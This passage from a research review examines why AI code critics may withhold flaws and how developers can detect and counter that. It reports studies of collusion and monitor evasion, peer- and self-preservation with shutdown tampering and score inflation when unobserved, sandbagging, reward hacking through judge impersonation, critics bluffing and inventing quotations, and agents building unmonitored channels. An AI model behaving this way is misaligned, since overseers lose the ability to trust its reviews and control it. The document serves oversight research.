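Both studies used probes on the agents' internal activity to look for collusion. Rose and colleagues fitted theirs to committee discussions and combined the scores of all four agents in five ways. On the committee task, the best methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 on every model. Without further fitting, four of the five methods scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on code review for Qwen3-32B, but the scores for gpt-oss-20b ranged from 0.57 to 0.80.

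A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most collusion. When Rose and colleagues allowed false alarms in only 1% of honest runs, their best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of the collusion in the new scenarios, which included code review.

Mohsin and Rahman found three pitfalls in such results. One is timing, because a monitor that scores a discussion after the vote can read the result. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990 on the committee task, but before the vote it had nothing to check. Language models that read the transcript scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

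A probe may also detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to follow it. In earlier tests, every colluder had received the instruction and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received it and refused. A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.46, no better than chance.

A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples seemed to solve this, with an AUROC of 1.00. But its AUROC fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and private messages from the model's input, leaving only what the agents themselves had written. On code review it fell from 1.00 to 0.75, so some signal remained. Part of the drop may have occurred because the edited input was unlike the probe's training data.

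The third pitfall is an unfair comparison with monitors that read the discussion, which cannot find what the colluders never wrote. Mohsin and Rahman built the best monitor they could for reading each agent's public position. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 5% of collusion attempts in the committee and 36% in code review. Their probe caught 86% and 87%, but largely because it could pick up the secret instruction.

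A critic that withheld a flaw for its own reasons would have no such instruction for a probe to detect. Two further experiments come closer to that case. In one, Mohsin and Rahman fitted a probe only to agents that had received the same instruction and chosen whether to join. In new scenarios, the probe distinguished agents that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.98. When the instruction was removed, it distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. The best version caught 45% of committee attempts and 49% of code-review attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. It wrongly flagged honest agents that coordinated in private more than any other honest agents, so it may partly detect agreement rather than bad intent.

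In the other experiment, the model learned the goal through training. One version was trained on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed, and a control version was trained on replies from honest coordinators. No prompt mentioned collusion, yet in a pilot the version trained on colluders voted for the target 96% of the time and the control never did. The instruction-sensitive probe separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995. It did almost as well on public messages written before any colluder had argued for the target.

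This is encouraging for detecting hidden goals, but the alarm threshold did not transfer. At the old threshold, the probe flagged every run with the trained-in goal and 21% to 28% of the honest runs. The probe fitted to decisions raised no false alarms but flagged only 14% of the runs it should have caught. The test covered ten committee scenarios, and the probes may have responded to a trace of the colluders' style left by training.

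### Critics given a motive

Telling a critic the consequences of its verdict gives it a possible motive without telling it what to do. *Context Over Content*, described earlier, tested this on three judging models, which mostly became more lenient, although the 58 of 72 comparisons counted as lenient include some with no change. A keyword search of 4,560 reasoning traces from one judge, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, found no mention of the consequences, so reading the traces would not have exposed the effect.

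The results don't fit well with the idea that the judges were protecting the other model. If they were, the threat of permanent shutdown should have had the largest effect. On subtly harmful answers from one benchmark, that threat lowered the share DeepSeek-R1 called unsafe by only 2.3 percentage points, while the threat of retraining lowered it by 7.1. The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came when good scores would lead to deployment. The researchers suspect that training gave the judges a general tendency to avoid conflict.

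A higher threshold for flagging answers would explain much of the result. When the prompt mentioned retraining, Qwen2.5-72B flagged fewer of the subtly harmful answers (32.7%, down from 38.7%) and fewer of the safe ones (7.3%, down from 10.0%). Its sensitivity, *d′*, works out at about 1.0 in both conditions. But DeepSeek-R1's sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 in the deployment condition, which a higher threshold alone does not explain.

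*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* comes closer to the case of a critic with an aim of its own. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with another model, then gave it a task that affected whether the other model would be shut down. All eight models tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected the other model without being asked, for example by introducing deliberate errors or tampering with the shutdown process. They did this as much as 99% of the time in some cases, and more often when the other model had been cooperative.

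Some of these models acted as critics. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a critic sometimes graded the other model accurately when it thought people were watching and altered the scores when it thought they weren't. That behaviour fits both the preference and the expectation of going unnoticed. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting the other model. The critic learned about its relationship with that model from documents it read during the task.

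This comes closest to unprompted concealment by a critic, but the researchers still staged the relationship and the threat. The results are also more about scores than written findings. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, explains that another model extracted the final scores from the transcripts to measure this kind of deception. As with self-attribution bias, an inflated grade does not show that the critic left the flaw out of its comments.

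The replication also describes models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. Refusing also interferes with oversight, but a developer who gets a refusal knows the work has not been reviewed.

Models differ a great deal in this respect. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models on shutdown decisions and found that some overrode the task strategically, some refused and some complied fully. Mentioning a peer in the prompt for a decision about the model's own shutdown raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. A developer can't infer from one model's behaviour whether another would protect its peers.

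### No documented case without a prompt

There appears to be no documented case of a critic hiding a flaw it had recognised in order to bring about some outcome, without being told to or given a staged motive. In the system-card tests described earlier, models omitted problems they had noticed, but the tests did not show that they did so for a purpose. Few published experiments have tested critics for this behaviour, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that it never happens.

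The closest result from a review task is ambiguous. Rose and colleagues adapted an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2026) in which two agents accept or reject each other's work. A software bug limited the length of their messages, so neither could send enough for the other to check. Nobody told them to collude, but in 229 of 480 rounds at least one agent accepted work it could not verify, which Rose and colleagues count as collusion.

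Another language model judged that the agents had stated any collusion in only two of the 229 rounds. Three of the five probe methods did no better than chance on these rounds, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agents colluded deliberately or judged poorly. In either case, an agent that could not see the work could not detect a flaw in it, so it did not withhold one in the sense used here. It may still have concealed that it had not checked the work.

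Agents have coordinated outside staged experiments. Rose and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents exploited a software vulnerability to create unmonitored channels, which they used to plan attacks. The incident makes it harder to dismiss covert cooperation between agents as an artifact of experiments, although these agents exchanged messages and were not reviewing each other's code.

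### Why ordinary causes may be enough

A sceptic can attribute the omissions that researchers have observed in ordinary reviews to reporting thresholds, leniency and difficulty articulating flaws. Evidence already exists for all three, so a hidden aim would be an extra assumption.

Graders make similar errors when they have nothing obvious to gain. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) found that judges of code give too much weight to clean structure and good names, and too little to defects that appear only when the program runs. One judge gave a codebase four out of five where a human expert gave it two. In another case, an agent correctly identified a clause that locked a customer into a contract for three years. The judge marked this a failure because the agent had not flagged a punctuation error.

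The order of the output can also cause omissions that look deliberate. If a judge has to give its score first, it may write its reasons to justify that score, and those reasons can leave out whatever counts against it.

*OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate computers. The most common error in every family of judges was accepting an unfinished task as a success. The judges relied far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failed runs that ended with a claim of success. A code critic that trusts a reassuring comment above the path function could miss the bug in the same way, even if the author wrote the comment to deceive it.

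The main reply to the sceptic is that a critic hiding a flaw on purpose would look much like one making an ordinary mistake. It could call a backdoor minor, accept a weak justification or write a vague comment. Evidence that most omissions are innocent therefore doesn't rule out a few deliberate ones, especially if they concern rare flaws with serious consequences. But if the two look the same, ordinary mistakes aren't evidence of deliberate silence either.

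### Critics that recognise a test

The sceptic could ask for a test in which a critic has a chance to hide a flaw but reports it. That result would be weaker evidence if the critic knew it was being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), whom Rose and colleagues cite, concluded that large language models often know when someone is evaluating them. Such awareness can change how a critic behaves, as with the critics that graded accurately only when they thought people were watching.

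Suppose a critic reports the flaw in all 300 tests. By a standard rule of thumb, a researcher can be 95% confident that it hides such flaws less than about 1% (3/300) of the time. But if the critic recognised 90% of them as tests and reported the flaws for that reason, only the other 30 were informative, and the limit rises to about 10% (3/30). A researcher who doesn't know how many tests the critic recognised can't tell which limit applies.

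Agents can also be harder to catch when they know about a monitor. Mohsin and Rahman told agents in the committee task that a monitor was reading their messages and internal activity. With the threshold unchanged, the share of collusion attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when the colluders were also instructed to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. These agents tried to evade the probe only because the prompt told them to, so the results may understate what a model trained against a probe could do.

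### What would tell the two apart

A deliberate critic should withhold some flaws more than others, depending on what the report would lead to and whether it expects anyone to check. A researcher could seed ordinary bugs and backdoors that are equally severe and equally easy to detect, and vary whether the critic has reason to think that a person will check its review. Invented withholding rates show what to look for:

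| Seeded flaw | Expects a check | Expects no check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 20% | 25% |
| Backdoor, if ordinary causes explain the silence | 20% | 25% |
| Backdoor, if the critic is protecting it | 20% | 60% |

When the critic expects no check, it withholds ordinary bugs 5 percentage points more often, perhaps because it works less carefully. If it is protecting the backdoor, it withholds that flaw 40 points more often, which is 35 points more than carelessness would explain.

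The sceptic's view would gain support if the critic withheld both kinds of flaw at the same rate, and if asking it to report everything lowered both rates equally. Researchers could also change the setup so that reporting the same flaw protects the other model instead of threatening it. A critic that aims to protect that model should then be more likely to report the flaw.

It would be stronger evidence of a deliberate omission if the critic named the flaw in its trace, said what it wanted to happen and decided to keep quiet, provided that nothing in the prompt suggested the plan. Flat results in the table's experiment would be harder to interpret, because a critic might take an obvious backdoor as a sign of a test and report it even when the prompt implies that nobody will check.

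## Getting critics to report what they detect

A remedy has to address the reason a critic leaves out a flaw. Telling a critic to report everything won't help much if it is lenient because it wrote the code itself, and moving the review to a new conversation won't help if the prompt still limits the review to severe issues. Some remedies are supported by experiments, while others are mostly sensible engineering advice.

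### Finding first, filtering afterwards

If the bar for reporting is too high, a developer can stop asking the critic to apply it. The critic then lists every candidate flaw with its confidence that the flaw is real and the severity if it is, and a later step chooses what to post. For the path function, the list might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Candidate flaw | Confidence | Severity | Decision | Reason |
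|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path test accepts `/safedir-old` | 60% | High | Post | Above the bar for severe flaws |
| Symbolic link can lead outside `/safedir` | 50% | High | Discard | No links in the folder today |
| Function prints error messages | 95% | Low | Discard | Style only |

Confidence and severity need separate columns because whether a flaw is worth reporting depends on both. With the rewards in the earlier example, a severe flaw was worth reporting at 23% confidence, but an ordinary one only at 75%. The reasons also help, because a programmer who knows that users can upload symbolic links will see that the second decision is wrong. The programmer could not have corrected it if the critic had dropped the finding without saying so.

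The prompt for the first step should not ask the critic to filter its findings. gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's prompting advice, warns against putting "find all issues" and "only report high-severity issues" in the same instruction. jc-aiwiki's *Claude prompting best practices* suggests the wording "Report every issue you find, including uncertain and low-severity ones."

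A noisy model can be a good choice for the first step. In tests by CodeRabbit, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of known issues, but only 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping. If a filter removed most of the bad comments and a tenth of the correct findings, the remaining comments would still cover about 63% of the known issues. A larger share of Opus 5's comments were worth keeping, but it caught fewer issues, and a filter can't add comments the model didn't write.

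The filter will make mistakes, so the suspicions it discards should be kept where people can check a sample of them. In the earlier example, a bar of 75% removed 40 suspicions that the critic held at 70% confidence, and 28 of them were real. Someone who checked ten at random would find about seven real bugs, enough to show that the bar was too high.

Published figures rarely allow this check. Anthropic says its reviewer raises an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines, but it doesn't say how many candidate issues the verification step discards. Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, describes a summary that lists every finding by severity. An auditor would want the same summary for the discarded candidates. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments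 from OpenAI's reviewer. That figure also covers only the comments the reviewer posted.

This remedy works only for flaws the critic writes down. If the critic can't put a flaw into words, or has a reason to hide it, the flaw will be missing from the candidate list too.

### A reviewer that did not write the code

To avoid leniency toward a model's own work, a developer can paste the code into a new conversation. As described earlier, GPT-5 judged its own patches more accurately this way. But the new conversation lacks information from the original one, such as the fact that the model skipped a test.

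A different model might also not share the author model's preference for familiar phrasing or any inclination it has to hide a flaw. How different it has to be is unclear. A commenter on the LessWrong post *When does debate help a weak judge* conjectured that a critic might miss the same errors as a judge from the same model family, and proposed testing critics from other families.

The replacement reviewer also has to be good enough at detecting flaws. Suppose the author model would detect 90% of the flaws in its own code and report 70% of those, while a weaker outside model would detect 60% and report 95% of those. The author model would still report more of the flaws, 63% against 57%, despite being more lenient.

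### Rewarding flaws that survive a check

Debate gives a critic a reason to report the flaws it detects. In the form that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. One system can answer a question and the other can act as its critic, with the judge deciding whether the answer stands. The critic gains whatever the answering system loses, so it gives up reward if it detects a flaw and keeps quiet, even if both systems are copies of the same model. Proponents hope that true objections are easier to defend than false ones. But as *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* points out, the training rewards persuasion rather than honesty, and a strong model may find ways to exploit a weak judge.

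Saunders and colleagues tested whether a simple version, two-step debate, would give a useful training signal. In this method, a human rejects an answer if the critique of it is helpful. They replaced the human with the model's own helpfulness score. They used pairs of summaries written by the same person, one honest and one with a deliberately hidden flaw, so that the right choice didn't depend on anyone finding the flaw. The model wrote several critiques of each summary, and the highest helpfulness score among them counted against that summary.

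The more critiques the model wrote, the more often this method picked the honest summary. But it never did as well as the plain yes/no score, and its accuracy seemed to level off below it. For this task, training on people's direct judgements of the summaries would probably have worked better than two-step debate.

Saunders and colleagues caution that larger models might do better. They also say that scoring critiques for severity might have worked better than scoring them for helpfulness, which may favour nitpicks. They expect debate to help most where direct judgements are systematically wrong. If raters sometimes overlook a flaw through carelessness, their errors average out over enough training data. But if nobody knows about a common security vulnerability, a discriminator trained on human labels won't learn to reject it. A critic could still point it out for a human to confirm. Summaries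 were too easy to judge for this advantage to show.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model through debate on hard mathematics problems. The model played both author and critic, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The author's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

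The author learned to fool the judge when there was no critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not fall afterwards. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers.

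Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. This happened because the critic gets no reward if all eight votes go to the author, but gets 0.125 for a quibble that sways one vote. It learned to point out steps that the author had skipped, but also to complain about the wording of the problem, for example that it didn't specify real or complex numbers.

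Debate thus encourages the critic to raise objections even when it has almost no confidence in them. That discourages withholding, but it also makes an objection poor evidence that the critic detected anything. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long arguments, which persuaded the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. With a weakened judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations.

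In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic a reason to keep quiet about flaws by telling it to mislead the judge. When a solution was wrong, the critic was supposed to argue that it was right. At first it often missed or conceded obvious errors. Later in training, with the weakened judge, it often invented errors instead, and the judge believed it. The author's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. The researchers call this a relatively mild test because a prompt told the critic to mislead, rather than earlier training having taught it to.

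The researchers also trained the critic with rewards based on the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately but improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Better incentives may therefore not be enough if whoever reads the critique doesn't accept a valid explanation.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared a judge that heard from a critic with one that heard only the author's defence, using code and logic problems. The critic raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them.

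Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* selected the best of several outputs instead of training the models, and found no measurable benefit from optimising the critic as well as the author. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from a fixed critic and concluded that the two sides must learn together. Both results may be right, because selecting among a few outputs probably puts much less pressure on a judge than long training does.

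### Training models to admit their own failures

A developer can also reward a model for disclosing its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes a report, called a "confession", after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a programming test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn more by admitting it.

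The model could lie in the confession too, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, faking it earns more reward on average. If a lie in the confession also works half the time, an honest admission earns more as long as the grader can verify it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the grader knows from the admission exactly where to look.

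OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting. One task required sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its actual length. The grader increasingly accepted these false counts. The same weak grader also scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly 100% of the failures.

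Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5 Thinking misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. It would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and 5.5% if it misbehaved in 80%. OpenAI says that in almost all of the unconfessed cases, the model was confused by the instructions or hadn't realised its mistake. Confessions therefore seem to improve reporting much more than detection, though OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept.

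Barak and colleagues found that the model admitted failures more often after a newer training run than before it. A sandbagging test seemed to be an exception. In most of the cases counted as failures on that test, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below a score that would block its deployment.

No published study appears to have tested confessions on a critic's omissions, but the method would be easy to adapt. After the review, a developer could ask the critic which possible flaws it had considered but left out. A reader can check an admission about the `startswith()` test in a minute, whereas a claim to have left nothing out is as hard to check as the code itself. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer honestly but not disclose things nobody thought to ask about.

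Unlike a reviewer in a fresh context, a confessing critic can draw on the reasoning and internal activity behind its review. But it is judging its own work in the same conversation, which tends to make models lenient, and the honesty reward would have to overcome that leniency.

Other researchers have tried to keep honesty training from affecting a model's ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in a small set of extra weights, which stay off while the model produces its main answer. The paper also describes an earlier method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models also admitted hidden objectives in adversarial tests, which suggests that training models to disclose one kind of problem can lead them to disclose others.

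Training can also suppress disclosure. *AuditBench* (2026) gave models 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and then trained them not to confess. They confessed less often afterwards, even on prompts that were not used in the training.

How often a model admits its failures can change even if nobody tries to suppress those admissions. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that often admitted failing at an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it in 20 separate runs of the same procedure, which rewarded only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another experiment, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding, produced admission rates from 19% to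 85%.

These were mostly small models on artificial tasks, and smaller tests with other model families showed a smaller spread. But the result suggests that a critic could stop mentioning its doubts after routine retraining while its bug-finding score stayed the same, so developers would need to measure disclosure each time.

Feng and colleagues found that directly rewarding admissions could restore them only while the model still produced some. Another remedy, penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts, roughly halved the spread in admission rates but also made the small models somewhat worse at the task.

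Confessions can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) asked models about quirks that researchers had planted in them, and the share that confessed varied greatly with the wording of the question. A control model with no planted quirk also gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession. A test of a critic's confessions therefore needs sound programs and complete reviews as controls.

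### What seeded flaws can establish

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, seeded flaws can put an upper limit on what the critic still withholds. Suppose the critic detects *n* seeded flaws and reports all of them. If its true withholding rate is *w*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *w*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *w* that makes this chance 5%:

*w* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of thumb used earlier. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3.

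| Seeded flaws detected, all of them reported | 95% upper limit on the withholding rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Only detected flaws count toward *n*. If a developer plants 100 flaws but the critic detects and reports only 80, the limit is 3.7%, and the other 20 are detection failures. One omission among 100 detected flaws raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%.

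The limit applies to the mixture of flaws in the test. If only five of the 100 flaws are backdoors, a perfect record shows only that the critic withholds fewer than 45% of backdoors. A hundred variations on ten bugs may provide little more evidence than ten flaws, for which the limit is 26%.

Seeded flaws also have to resemble real ones. CriticGPT learned to omit kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, so testing it on more of the usual inserted bugs would have overstated its ability. Putting back bugs that a team has already fixed would be more realistic, although the critic might have seen the fixes in its training data. If the critic recognises the seeded flaws as a test, a perfect record on them may not carry over to ordinary work.

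The test should cover the whole review system, including its filter. If the critic lists all 100 flaws but the filter discards ten, the reader doesn't learn about those ten.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

A seeded-flaw test doesn't show how many real flaws remain in a particular program. Two reviewers can provide an estimate, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose reviewer A finds 40 flaws, reviewer B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. B found half of A's flaws. If B is equally likely to find any flaw, whether or not A found it, then B's 30 are also about half of the total, which must be about 60:

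40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, so about ten remain.

The weak point is independence. Two language models with similar training will often find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. All of these situations produce the same two lists:

| Situation | True number of flaws | Estimate |
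|---|---|---|
| B finds half of all flaws, whether or not A found them | 60 | 60 |
| B finds half of the flaws that A found but only a fifth of the others | 90 | 60 |
| As in the first row, plus 40 flaws that neither can detect | 100 | 60 |
| As in the first row, plus 40 flaws that both detect and neither reports | 100 | 60 |

In the last two rows, half of the flaws are missing from both lists, but the estimate is that only ten are. The method also can't show whether the missing flaws went undetected or were detected but not reported. A researcher would need separate evidence of detection to find out.

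The estimate can also be too high. If each list contains five false alarms that the other reviewer didn't raise, the real counts are 35 and 25, and the estimate drops to about 44. Specialisation also inflates the estimate. If one reviewer looks mainly for security bugs and the other for wrong calculations, they will share few findings even if together they have found nearly everything.

Seeded flaws can help correct for shared blind spots. In the example, assuming that the two reviewers find flaws independently gives an estimated total of 60, of which they found 50 (83%). Suppose a developer plants 100 flaws in similar code and the reviewers together report only 70. If real flaws are as hard to find as planted ones, the 50 they found are about 70% of the total, so the total is about 71. But if both reviewers report seeded backdoors and leave out real ones, the corrected estimate will also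 be too low.
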